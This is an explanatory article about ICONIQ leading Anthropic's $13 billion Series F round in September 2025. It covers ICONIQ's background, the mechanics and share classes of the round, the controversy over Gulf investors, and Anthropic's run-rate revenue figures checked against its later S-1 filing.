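# ICONIQ and Anthropic's $13 billion Series F round of September 2025

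## ICONIQ and Anthropic before the round

In September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, raised $13 billion by selling shares to private investors in its Series F round. The San Francisco investment firm ICONIQ led the round, with the fund manager Fidelity and the venture capital firm Lightspeed as co-leads (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's founders made AI safety its purpose, but its work costs far more than they could pay themselves, so anyone who cares about AI safety has some reason to ask who the investors are and what they think they are buying.

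### From wealth manager to venture investor

ICONIQ began by managing money for people who had become rich in technology. It avoided the press for more than a decade. Mathews (2024) interviewed its cofounder Divesh Makan for *Inside Iconiq Growth, one of Silicon Valley’s most mysterious venture capital funds*, one of the few detailed accounts of the firm. Makan became known for managing money for Facebook's founders. In 2011 he left Morgan Stanley, taking a list of rich technology and celebrity clients with him, and cofounded ICONIQ.

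The firm does not publish its client list. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Seeks $170 Billion Valuation in Iconiq-Led Funding Round* summarises a July 2025 Financial Times report that named four of the firm's wealth-management clients: Mark Zuckerberg and Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and Jack Dorsey of Twitter. Mathews reported that by 2024 the wealth business managed some $60 billion for fewer than 300 families. The typical family had more than $1 billion in assets and over $250 million to invest with ICONIQ. Staff also handle these families' taxes, property and philanthropy, work that a very rich family might otherwise hire its own office to do. Clients generally pay up to 1.5% of their managed assets a year, according to ICONIQ Capital's *Client Relationship Summary* (2024), a disclosure for the US securities regulator.

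ICONIQ started its venture arm, ICONIQ Growth, in 2013. It had already made one-off investments in start-ups for its wealth clients, and one of those clients, the SurveyMonkey chief executive Dave Goldberg, encouraged Makan to raise a proper fund. Will Griffith joined from the venture firm TCV to help launch it. The arm mostly buys stakes in young companies that already have paying customers. About half the time, it first invests when a start-up is at its Series B and makes around $10 million a year. By mid-2024, the arm had raised $21 billion and backed more than 140 companies, of which 27 had gone public.

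Albergotti (2025), in *Why Figma's IPO was a defining moment for investor Iconiq*, reports that ICONIQ's early pitch offered founders both money and access to people like Zuckerberg and Jeff Weiner, who then ran LinkedIn. ICONIQ's staff log every introduction they make for a portfolio company in sales-tracking software, and they counted more than 1,150 in 2023. They also host a couple of hundred dinners a year.

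The network could get ICONIQ into a company early, as it did with Figma, which makes design software. Weiner introduced the firm to Figma's two founders in 2013, before the venture fund existed, and ICONIQ joined the seed round that year and several later rounds, according to ICONIQ's *Celebrating Authentic, Customer Obsessed, Product-First Founders*. Figma listed on the New York Stock Exchange on 31 July 2025, and its market value soon passed $60 billion.

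ICONIQ had an earlier success with the data company Snowflake. It first invested $55 million in 2017 and kept adding to its stake. Maloney (2020), in *Here's who made a killing from Snowflake's blockbuster IPO*, puts that stake at 12% at the 2020 listing, bought for $245 million, while Mathews gives nearly 14% and a total investment of $361 million. Snowflake was valued at close to $68 billion at the time, so by either estimate ICONIQ's stake was worth more than $8 billion.

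The older funds, at least, also did well as a whole. ICONIQ would not disclose its returns, but a person familiar with them told Mathews that the 2013 fund had returned 2.7 times its investors' money after fees, the 2014 fund 5.5 times and the 2017 fund 5.4 times. The 2019 fund stood at 1.9 times.

ICONIQ's judgement was shakier at the top of the market. *Inside ICONIQ Capital* (Newcomer, 2022), which draws on a private fundraising presentation, reports that the firm put $5.2 billion into companies in 2021 alone, often at prices that Newcomer thought hard to justify once technology shares fell. The partners seem to have drawn a similar lesson, because they committed to no new companies in 2022. When they started investing again, they turned to AI, making six new AI investments in the year to July 2024, all around the Series B stage. Anthropic was a very different investment, since ICONIQ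 came to it late and at an enormous price. The firm's seventh growth fund, its largest at the time, held $5.75 billion, less than ICONIQ eventually put into Anthropic.

### Whose money ICONIQ invests

Zuckerberg is one of the famous clients press reports often mention when introducing ICONIQ, but nothing in the way the firm works makes it safe to infer that his money went into Anthropic. Such an investment would be odd, because he runs Meta, which builds competing AI models.

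A client of ICONIQ's wealth business has an adviser who manages a portfolio, much of it in funds that other firms run. An investor in one of ICONIQ's own venture funds is a limited partner, who commits money to a pool and lets ICONIQ choose the companies. One person can be both, but the legal relationships are separate, and ICONIQ states in the small print on its website that being a limited partner does not in itself make someone a client. Wealth clients supplied most of the first venture fund's $509 million and made up about two-thirds of its investors. By the seventh fund they supplied less than 20% of the money, Griffith told Mathews. Much of the rest comes from institutions. RIT Capital Partners, a British investment trust, has invested in six ICONIQ funds since 2015, according to RIT's *ICONIQ Capital*.

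ICONIQ Capital acknowledges in its client summary that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest. The firm earns fees on its own funds as well as on its clients' accounts, so it has an incentive to steer clients into those funds. Chad Boeding, one of its cofounders, left in 2018 to start a rival adviser that would not sell its own funds, according to InvestmentNews' *Iconiq Capital co-founder leaves to start rival wealth-management firm* (2018).

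Moskovitz is the client best known in AI safety. Anthropic (2021) announced in May of that year that he had joined its first round, a $124 million Series A led by the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and their fortune has supplied most of its money, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The couple funded AI safety research long before ChatGPT and moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns, Coacci (2025) reports in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*.

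Moskovitz also sat on ICONIQ's advisory board, according to Newcomer's 2022 list, so he had ties to both companies years before they did business with each other. There is no good evidence that he brought them together or that any of his money was in the Series F. Anthropic did not name him among the round's significant investors, and ICONIQ's partners refuse to discuss who their clients are.

### Anthropic in March 2025

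Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with six colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' profit with the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors may therefore lawfully put other considerations ahead of investors' returns. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board.

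In March 2025 Anthropic announced a $3.5 billion Series E at a valuation of $61.5 billion, led by Lightspeed with Fidelity among the participants. Anthropic did not name ICONIQ as an investor, and ICONIQ seems to have owned nothing in the company at that point. It first invested later in 2025, at the Series F valuation of $183 billion, according to 金融界's *造富盛宴临近兑现* (2026), a Chinese report that cites people familiar with the matter.

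### How a priced round works

Both deals were priced rounds, in which a company issues new shares at a price per share agreed with its investors. The lead investor proposes or negotiates the price and other terms, and usually commits a large sum. Other investors then decide whether to join. ICONIQ took the lead role in July 2025 when, according to the Financial Times, it submitted proposed terms to Anthropic.

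Investors in such a round normally receive preferred stock, which carries rights that the common shares of founders and employees lack. The most important is the investors' right to get their money back before common shareholders are paid if someone buys the company.

Silicon Legal's *Women in Tech Equity Financing Reference Sheet* (2025) defines a round's pre-money valuation as what the parties consider the company worth before the investment, and its post-money valuation as that figure plus the new funds. Headlines nearly always use the post-money figure.

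A hypothetical company has 8 million shares. Investors agree that it is worth $80 million before they invest, so each share costs $10. They invest $20 million and receive 2 million new preferred shares. The post-money valuation is $100 million, and the new investors own 2 million of the 10 million shares, or 20%.

A founder with 4 million shares owned half of this company before the round and owns 40% after it, without having sold anything. This drop in ownership is called dilution. At $10 a share, the founder's holding is worth $40 million both before and after the round, but the founder now has a smaller say in the company and a smaller share of any future gain.

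Suppose the company then struggles and is sold for $30 million. The new investors can claim their $20 million first, leaving $10 million for everyone else. With common stock, they would have received only their 20%, or $6 million. If the company instead sold for $300 million, the investors would do better to convert their preferred shares to common stock and collect 20%, or $60 million. This protection is also why a headline valuation tends to overstate a company's value a little, since it applies the price of the safest shares to all of them.

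Anthropic's pre-money valuation in March 2025 was $58 billion, so investors received slightly less than 6% of the company for their $3.5 billion.

### Why ICONIQ said it invested

ICONIQ gave its reasons in *Partnering with Anthropic*, a post on its website, and Makan added a short statement to Anthropic's announcement. ICONIQ had just committed a great deal of money to Anthropic, so it had a strong incentive to praise the company. ICONIQ concedes in the post's disclaimer that its views may be subjective and that it has left out any conflicts of interest, "which may be significant".

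ICONIQ dates its first meeting with Anthropic to early 2023, although it says later in the same post that it has known the company's leaders for "many years". Between that meeting and the deal, it introduced them to Fortune 500 executives and other business leaders, many of whom, it says, later built their AI plans around Anthropic. Amodei also spoke at ICONIQ's conference for chief executives. ICONIQ gave Anthropic this support before investing, though it usually gives it to companies it has already invested in.

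ICONIQ does not explain why it waited so long to buy. In May 2023, a few months after that first meeting, other investors were buying Anthropic shares at a valuation of about $5 billion, according to 金融界. ICONIQ was still spending slowly then, after its 2022 pause. It may also have wanted proof that businesses would pay for Claude. That would fit the reasons it gave for investing, most of which concern customers.

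The first of those reasons is Anthropic's focus on developers. ICONIQ argues that Anthropic set out from the start to win them over, seeing them as the source of innovation in companies, and that Claude stands out at coding, complex reasoning and agentic work, where a model carries out a task of many steps by itself. It cites more than 300,000 business customers. It also likes that Anthropic runs its models at scale on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and believes that no other leading AI developer does the same.

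Some of this evidence comes from companies ICONIQ already knew. The six it names as examples of Anthropic's customers include Snowflake, in which ICONIQ was a large shareholder at the listing, and Block, the payments company that Jack Dorsey runs. Nothing suggests that either chose Claude as a favour, and ICONIQ may well have learned more from customers it knew than an outsider could have. But ICONIQ also introduced customers to Anthropic, so it may have helped create some of the demand it cites as a reason for investing. It does not say how much business its introductions brought in.

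In the post, ICONIQ presents safety mainly as a selling point. It praises Anthropic's early work on "AI safety and reliability" as one reason businesses trust Claude with important work. Makan similarly said that the investment "reflects our belief in their values", and that business leaders find Claude reliable and Anthropic focused on the long term.

This argument has some merit, because a bank or a law firm does not want a model that makes things up or ignores instructions. If safety research reduces such failures, it helps sales. But "safety" has two meanings here. Customers can see whether Claude is dependable at work and will pay for that. The dangers that led Anthropic's founders to start the company, such as a very capable system escaping human control, would mostly affect people who are not customers, so Anthropic has a much weaker commercial reason to spend money on preventing them.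 ICONIQ credits Amodei with a clear view of AI's risks, but it does not discuss cases where caution would reduce Anthropic's revenue, and it mentions neither the Long-Term Benefit Trust nor the company's legal form.

ICONIQ, which praised Anthropic's values, has also invested in OpenAI, according to *From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, an October 2026 Reuters list carried by KSL. The list does not give the date of the OpenAI investment.

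## How a $5 billion deal became a $13 billion round

In March 2025 Anthropic signalled that it wanted to raise about $5.5 billion in total that year, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025). The Series E had already brought in $3.5 billion of that. Six months later Anthropic had raised another $13 billion, more than six times the remaining amount of about $2 billion.

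### The reports of July and August

Until the deal closed, nearly all the information about it came from anonymous sources. People close to a deal often gain from making it look popular, so their numbers deserve some caution. Anthropic did not immediately reply when PYMNTS asked about the numbers in July.

The valuation under discussion rose from $100 billion on 16 July to $150 billion by 25 July. *Anthropic in talks to raise funding at $150 billion valuation* (Sultanli, 2025) summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic wanted to raise at least $3 billion, and perhaps $5 billion, at the higher valuation and was talking to MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. On 29 July the Financial Times reported that ICONIQ would lead a $5 billion round at a $170 billion valuation.

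The reported price had risen by 70% in less than two weeks. Investors may have bid it up, but the first two figures came out early in the talks and may have been little more than opening positions.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears Funding at $170 Billion Valuation* (2025, corrected 15 August) is the best evidence on ICONIQ's own commitment. Bloomberg's sources expected a round of $3 billion to $5 billion and said that ICONIQ was in talks to invest about $1 billion. That would have been between a fifth and a third of the money, a normal share for a lead investor.

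Anthropic first sought $3 billion and considered $5 billion only because investors were so interested, according to The Information's *Anthropic Revenue Pace Nears $5 Billion in Run-Up to Mega Round*, which relies on one person who had spoken to the company's executives. On 21 August the target doubled to as much as $10 billion. Bloomberg's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise Up to $10 Billion in New Funding* (2025) attributes the increase to strong demand from investors, who were watching Anthropic's revenue grow very fast.

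Anthropic announced on 2 September that it had raised $13 billion at a post-money valuation of $183 billion. S&P Global (2025) counts the round among August's deals, so the investors probably committed their money shortly before the announcement. Either another $3 billion came in during the last days of August, or Bloomberg's sources had slightly outdated information.

### Why the price barely moved

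Anthropic raised $13 billion at a post-money valuation of $183 billion, which means its pre-money valuation was $170 billion. The Financial Times and Bloomberg had reported that same $170 billion figure in July, weeks before the announcement. The simplest explanation is that ICONIQ and Anthropic agreed on a pre-money valuation of $170 billion and kept that price as more investors joined.

None of the July and August reports specifies whether $170 billion was a pre-money or a post-money figure, but the difference is small. If it already included $5 billion of new money, the pre-money figure in July was $165 billion, and the price per share rose by about 3% before the deal closed. If it included only $3 billion, the rise was less than 2%. In every case, the round more than doubled in size at nearly the same price per share.

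This is a little surprising, since a seller with too many buyers would normally raise the price. Anthropic did not explain its choice in the announcement, but it may have wanted the cash more than a higher valuation. Raising the price would also have meant reopening terms that ICONIQ and others had already accepted, and some of them might have withdrawn.

The larger round diluted existing shareholders more. A $5 billion investment at a pre-money valuation of $170 billion would have bought 2.9% of the company, while $13 billion bought 7.1%, at least nominally. A founder or employee who owned 1% of Anthropic before the round would have kept about 0.97% after the smaller deal and about 0.93% after the larger one. Most shareholders would probably accept that difference in exchange for the company having $8 billion more in the bank.

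If ICONIQ invested the $1 billion that Bloomberg reported in August, it supplied less than 8% of the final $13 billion. It may have increased its commitment as the round grew, but Anthropic did not announce how much any investor put in. ICONIQ's importance in the Series F therefore came at least as much from proposing the terms that the other investors accepted as from the amount it invested.

### Two kinds of share

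Series F investors did not all pay the same price, although the 7.1% figure assumes they did. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page from a marketplace for private-company shares, lists two classes of Series F stock. Anthropic issued about 89.2 million F-1 shares at $140.97 each, for $12.58 billion, and about 20.1 million F-2 shares at $20.93 each, for $420 million. The two amounts add up to the $13 billion Anthropic announced.

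At the price F-1 investors paid, the F-2 buyers' shares were worth about $2.83 billion, nearly seven times what they cost. F-2 accounts for 3% of the money in the round and 18% of the shares.

The F-2 price probably dates from an older agreement, because three other Anthropic rounds also included shares at $20.93. Forge lists 77.1 million shares at that price in March 2025, when the main Series E price was $56.09, and more in both of the 2026 rounds. In the second of those, in May 2026, new investors were paying $589.01, so the buyers at $20.93 must already have had a right to that price.

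Convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares, would produce this pattern. The conversion price is either fixed in advance or set at a discount to what new investors pay. Other entries in Forge's list look like the discounted kind, because in three rounds one class of shares sold for exactly 90% of the main price. The parties may have agreed on the $20.93 price in 2023, since it falls between the $11.23 that investors paid that May and the $30 they paid that October.

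*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) provides separate evidence that Anthropic borrowed in this way. It attributes most of the company's loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026 to an accounting effect. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the notes it owed, and it had to record the increase as a loss. This shows that Anthropic had issued notes on a large scale, but it does not connect them to the F-2 shares. Warrants, which give their holder the right to buy shares at a set price, could explain the $20.93 just as well.

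Whether the F-2 shares came from notes or warrants affects how much cash Anthropic received in September. If they came from notes, the lenders had already paid, and the round brought in $12.58 billion of new cash. If they came from warrants, the holders paid their $420 million when they bought the shares. ICONIQ almost certainly bought F-1 shares in either case, because it had no earlier investment in Anthropic that could have entitled it to the old price.

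The cheap shares also make the dilution larger than it looks. At $140.97 a share, a $183 billion valuation implies roughly 1.3 billion shares. The two new classes together contain 109.3 million, or 8.4% of that total, whereas dividing $13 billion by $183 billion gives 7.1%. The difference comes from promises that Anthropic had apparently made to earlier backers, and the Series F investors had no part in it.

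Existing shareholders gained less than the headline valuation suggests. The valuation nearly tripled between March and September, from $61.5 billion to $183 billion, while the share price grew about 2.5-fold, from $56.09 to $140.97. The rest of the increase came from new money and from shares issued since March.

Forge estimates valuations from the certificates of incorporation that companies file, and its totals do not always match Anthropic's announcements. For example, the two classes it lists for March 2025 add up to $4.5 billion, but Anthropic announced a $3.5 billion round. The totals for the Series F do match.

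### Repayment and dividends

Forge also lists the shares' rights, which are mild. In a sale of the company, F-1 investors can claim $140.97 a share ahead of common shareholders, and F-2 investors only $20.93. The shares are "non-participating", so investors give up this claim if they convert to common stock, which they can do one for one.

If a buyer had paid $100 billion for Anthropic soon after the round, an even split over 1.3 billion shares would have come to about $77 a share. The F-1 investors would instead have claimed their $140.97 a share and got all their money back, while common stockholders absorbed the loss. At any price above roughly $183 billion, the F-1 investors would have done better to convert to common stock.

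This simple protection was also strong. All classes of Anthropic's preferred stock rank equally for repayment, and investors had paid a total of about $23 billion for the classes that Forge lists up to September 2025. Ignoring any debts, ICONIQ and the other F-1 investors would have lost money in a sale only if the buyer paid less than that, which was about an eighth of the Series F valuation.

The dividend mattered much less. The stated rate is 6% a year, or about $8.46 on an F-1 share, but it is "non-cumulative", so the company owes shareholders nothing for a year without a dividend. Fast-growing companies rarely pay dividends, so investors in this kind of stock do not usually count on them.

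### Who else invested

Anthropic named ICONIQ, its two co-leads and 19 other "significant" investors. Two of the 19 are arms of the fund manager T. Rowe Price, so the 22 names represent 21 separate groups.

| Kind of investor | Named in the Series F |
| --- | --- |
| Venture and growth firms | ICONIQ, Lightspeed, General Catalyst, Insight Partners, General Atlantic |
| Managers of mutual funds and similar funds | Fidelity, T. Rowe Price, BlackRock, Baillie Gifford, WCM |
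| Hedge funds and trading firms | Altimeter, Coatue, D1, XN, Jane Street |
| Private equity firms and bank-run funds | Blackstone, TPG, Goldman Sachs's growth equity arm |
| Sovereign wealth funds | GIC (Singapore), Qatar Investment Authority |
| Pension funds | Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan |

The categories are rough, since several of these firms fit more than one. Coatue and Altimeter, for instance, trade listed shares and invest in start-ups.

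Only a small minority of the named investors are traditional venture firms. Even a big venture fund has only a few billion dollars to spread over many companies, while the $13 billion round averages about $600 million per named investor. Anthropic could raise that much only by going to firms that manage far more money, much of it for ordinary savers and pensioners. Many of these firms mainly buy listed shares, and a late private round lets them invest in a company before it goes public.

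Five of the 21 (Fidelity, Lightspeed, General Catalyst, D1 and Jane Street) are also among the key investors Forge lists for the Series E. Most of the significant investors in the Series F therefore came from outside the group that had backed Anthropic six months earlier.

The July reports named ICONIQ as the only leader. In late August, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly in talks to raise $10B in new funding* (2025) listed Lightspeed as an expected participant, alongside TPG, Spark Capital and Menlo Ventures, and did not mention Fidelity. By September the round had grown, and Lightspeed and Fidelity were both co-leads. Anthropic did not explain how the three firms divided the work, but it described the round as "led by ICONIQ" before it mentioned the others, which fits the reports that ICONIQ had proposed the terms. Both co-leads already knew the company well from the Series E, which probably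 helped.

Anthropic's list does not include Spark or Menlo, both earlier investors, or Amazon or MGX, which had reportedly held talks with the company. These firms may still have bought shares. Anthropic did not define "significant", and its list is alphabetical, so it does not show who invested most.

### The argument over Gulf money

The Qatar Investment Authority, which invests the Qatari state's wealth, was the most controversial investor on the list. Anthropic had refused money from the region before. In early 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic stake, then worth more than $1 billion, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. Anthropic's founders were not running the sale, but they had the right to reject a buyer.

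Dario Amodei had also argued publicly that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI is introduced. He said authoritarian states might otherwise overpower democracies and might use AI to abuse their own citizens.

In July 2025, while the round was taking shape, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes parts of it. Amodei accepted that the investment would "enrich dictators", called this "a real downside" and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought a company could hardly operate on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

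He argued for going ahead on competitive grounds. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more available to invest, and said that without access to it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". Staying on the frontier matters more to Anthropic than to most companies, because its founders believe that a safety-minded developer can do more good if it is among the leaders. If they are right, falling behind would also be bad for people outside the company.

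Amodei also proposed that Anthropic accept only narrow, purely financial stakes, so that the investors would gain no control over its operations, according to MoneyOval's *Gulf State Capital May Drive Anthropic’s $150B Valuation Bid*. He recognised that this might not keep out softer kinds of influence in the long run. A company that expects to need more money from its investors has a reason to keep them happy even if they have no vote, because they can decline to join the next round.

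The critics saw a company abandoning its principles. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasts the message with Claude's "constitution", which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave and draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It seemed hypocritical to teach a chatbot to value freedom and equality while taking money from governments that restrict both. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) also calls the decision an ethical reversal, but is more sympathetic and suggests that AI companies may be unable to avoid the problem.

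Amodei could answer part of this criticism. His earlier warnings were mostly about who controls powerful AI, and a shareholder with no say in the company and no access to its technology does not control its AI. One can consistently want democracies to stay ahead in AI and let a Qatari fund share in the profits. But this defence is harder to square with the FTX sale, when Anthropic considered a Saudi buyer a security risk even though that buyer would also have acquired a minority stake. It seems fair to conclude that the company's policy changed, mainly because it needed money.

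The limit on control also does not address the first objection, that the returns would make authoritarian rulers richer. Amodei acknowledged this but thought the benefit was worth it.

Amodei's case depends partly on how much Anthropic needed the money, and the Series F is weak evidence for it. Investors from elsewhere were so eager that Anthropic could raise its target from $3 billion to $13 billion within weeks. Qatar's contribution is unknown, but Anthropic would very probably have beaten its original target without it. However, Amodei wrote his message before the full demand was clear, and he was thinking about a competition that would last for years and cost far more than one round could raise.

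Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) describes Gulf sovereign wealth as a source of capital that Anthropic had "previously ignored". After September the company pursued it openly. Amodei met MGX's chief executive while touring the Middle East in October, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Held Funding Talks With MGX During Mideast Tour* (2025), and Forge lists MGX and the Qatari fund among the key investors in Anthropic's next round, in February 2026. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reports that MGX was then discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars in a round of more than $20 billion. That would be less than 5% of the round, too little to give MGX much leverage over Anthropic, and far less than the $100 billion that Amodei had used to justify the change.

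## The revenue figures and the stated uses of the money

When the Series F investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, the company's revenue over the previous twelve months was less than $3 billion. The investors were paying for growth, and most of the evidence for it came from a few figures that Anthropic chose to publish.

### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic put its run-rate revenue at about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and at more than $5 billion by August. The Financial Times reported a figure of around $4 billion in late July, according to OODA Loop's *Iconiq set to lead $5bn funding round for AI start-up Anthropic*.

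Run-rate revenue is a company's recent sales scaled up to a full year. A run rate of $5 billion means Anthropic was taking in about $417 million a month, though it had earned only about $2 billion since January. Revenue for all of 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026), so Anthropic did not earn $5 billion that year even with four more months of fast growth.

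An annual run rate is a larger extrapolation when a product has a shorter revenue record. Anthropic said that Claude Code, its coding tool, had a run rate above $500 million, about a tenth of the company's total. The tool had fully launched in May, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. A run rate of $500 million is about $42 million a month, so the tool had probably earned no more than $125 million since the launch.

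Anthropic also reported that its number of large accounts had grown nearly sevenfold in a year. It counted any customer with more than $100,000 in run-rate revenue, so a firm that spent $8,400 in a single month could qualify. It did not say how many such accounts there were. The S-1 used a stricter test, $100,000 of revenue over the previous twelve months. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers met it by September 2026. Because the tests differ, the 2025 number cannot be calculated from this one.

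The count of 300,000 business customers, which ICONIQ repeated when it explained its investment, probably mattered less than it sounds. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, 11,900 large customers supplied 74% of revenue a year later, and about 40 million smaller ones supplied the rest.

### How run-rate revenue misleads

US accounting rules do not define run-rate revenue, and Anthropic did not explain its method in the announcement. A company might multiply its latest month's revenue by twelve or its latest quarter's by four, and the first method gives a higher figure when revenue is growing this fast. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Techzine, but its fourth-quarter revenue multiplied by four was only $8.2 billion.

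The Financial Times figure was for "annual recurring revenue", a term that software companies normally use for subscriptions they expect customers to renew. Most of Anthropic's revenue instead rises and falls with use, because developers pay for each token, a small chunk of text that the model reads or writes. Sacra puts usage-based sales at 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions at 21%. The split in August 2025 may have been different, but Anthropic was already selling heavily to developers.

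A run rate is calculated as if prices and usage will stay the same, but both can change. Customers who pay by the token can leave without cancelling anything. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, though revenue still rose because customers used Claude so much more.

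Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none exceeded 10%, so losing a few of them could hurt the company. Anthropic did not publish a comparable figure in September 2025, when it was much smaller and may well have depended even more on its biggest customers.

Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in those nine months, or roughly $2 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. It would lose that income if it enforced those rules perfectly.

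Sales through cloud companies further complicate the revenue figures. Suppose a customer pays Amazon $100 to use Claude, and Amazon keeps $20. Anthropic can record $100 of revenue and a $20 cost (gross accounting) or $80 of revenue (net accounting). Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, found that the S-1 uses the gross method for cloud marketplaces. OpenAI reports certain cloud sales net, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, so the two companies' revenue figures are hard to compare. Gross accounting doesn't change profit, but it makes Anthropic look bigger and its valuation look lower relative to sales.

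### Checking the claims against the S-1

Anthropic's figures for 2025 appear largely accurate. The S-1 and its November 2026 amendment contain quarterly revenue back to the end of 2024, which outsiders can compare with the run rates that Anthropic and the press gave at the time.

*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives revenue of $197 million for the last quarter of 2024. Fortune (2026) reports $787 million for the second quarter of 2025, from documents that Anthropic showed to prospective investors. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives $1,382 million for the third quarter. Revenue for the other quarters can be calculated by subtraction from Sacra's totals for longer periods.

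| Run rate | Monthly revenue it implies | Average monthly revenue in the S-1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About $1 billion, start of 2025 | $83 million | $66 million in the quarter before, $125 million in the quarter after |
| About $4 billion, July 2025 | $333 million | $262 million in the quarter before, $461 million in July to September |
| Over $5 billion, August 2025 | Over $417 million | $461 million in July to September |
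| $9 billion, end of 2025 | $750 million | $680 million in the quarter before, $1,577 million in the quarter after |

Each run rate is consistent with revenue that rose steadily from quarter to quarter. The August figure looks slightly conservative, since annualized revenue for July to September was $5.5 billion. The close match also suggests that Anthropic calculated its run rates on the same gross basis as the revenue in its accounts.

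Anthropic does not seem to have inflated its headline revenue number. But quarterly averages cannot show the revenue for any single month, and the check does not cover the separate figure for Claude Code.

The August run rate badly underestimated Anthropic's future revenue, an error in the investors' favour. Anthropic earned about $35 billion in the twelve months from October 2025, seven times what the run rate implied.

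### What the price looked like next to revenue

The $183 billion valuation was about 37 times Anthropic's run-rate revenue. Anthropic raised money twice more before it listed. It announced a run rate of $14 billion with the February 2026 round, and Sacra reports that round's valuation as $380 billion. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that the May round valued the company at $965 billion, including the new investment, and Fortune (2026) gives that month's run rate as $47 billion.

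| Round | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation divided by run rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | Just over $5 billion | About 37 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | About 27 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | About 21 |

The valuation grew about fivefold in these eight months and the run rate grew more than ninefold. Revenue growth therefore more than accounts for the rise in the valuation, and the 2025 investors' gains did not depend on anyone later paying an even higher multiple of revenue.

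It was not obvious at the time that $183 billion was a fair price. If Anthropic's run rate had stayed at $5 billion and the multiple had still fallen to 21, the company would have been worth $105 billion, and the Series F investors would have lost over 40% on paper. If revenue had doubled, they would have made about 15%. They needed very fast growth to earn a good return, and in September 2025 they had seen less than a year of such growth at anything like this scale.

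The lower multiple in 2026 does not show that the earlier investors overpaid. Investors usually pay more per dollar of revenue for a small, fast-growing company than for a large one, because no company can multiply its sales by five every year. The multiple also falls in the weeks between agreeing on a price and closing the deal, as revenue keeps rising. In July, the reported $170 billion valuation was about 43 times the reported run rate. By September the multiple was 37, mainly because Anthropic's revenue had grown while its valuation had hardly risen.

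Revenue multiples also leave out costs. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that the $965 billion valuation made sense only if Anthropic kept 40% to 50% of its revenue after the direct costs of serving customers and reached at least $345 billion in revenue by 2030. If the share it kept fell below 35%, PitchBook thought the company would be worth 70% to 81% less. Buyers in September 2025 also had to estimate these costs, with far less information.

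### Three uses and no budget

Anthropic said it would use the Series F money to expand its "capacity to meet growing enterprise demand", deepen its safety research and support international expansion. It gave no amounts or timetable, so the order of the list is the only hint of its priorities.

Most readers took Anthropic's word "capacity" to mean computing power, and they were probably right, though Anthropic did not mention computing power and the word could also include sales staff and support engineers. Supplying ordinary software to one more customer costs little. A large AI model must do new calculations for every request, so Anthropic needs more chips as its business grows, and it also needs chips to train the next model.

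Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the amended S-1, says that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs grew by 382% in a year to about $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That puts them at about $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when the round closed. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $1.38 billion, about two-thirds of those costs.

The 68 cents was an improvement on the first half of 2025, when Anthropic earned about 50 cents. A year after the round it earned $1.72, down from $2.08 a quarter earlier. At 68 cents, sales could not pay the computing bill, let alone salaries, so someone else had to cover the difference. Anthropic did not necessarily lose money on each sale, because the computing costs include training and research as well as answering customers.

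However, Anthropic's operations used only about $2 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2025, according to Sacra. Even with equipment purchases, which that figure excludes, the round was much larger than Anthropic needed to pay its current bills. Anthropic more likely raised the money so that it could sign contracts for future computing power, since suppliers want to know that a customer will be able to pay.

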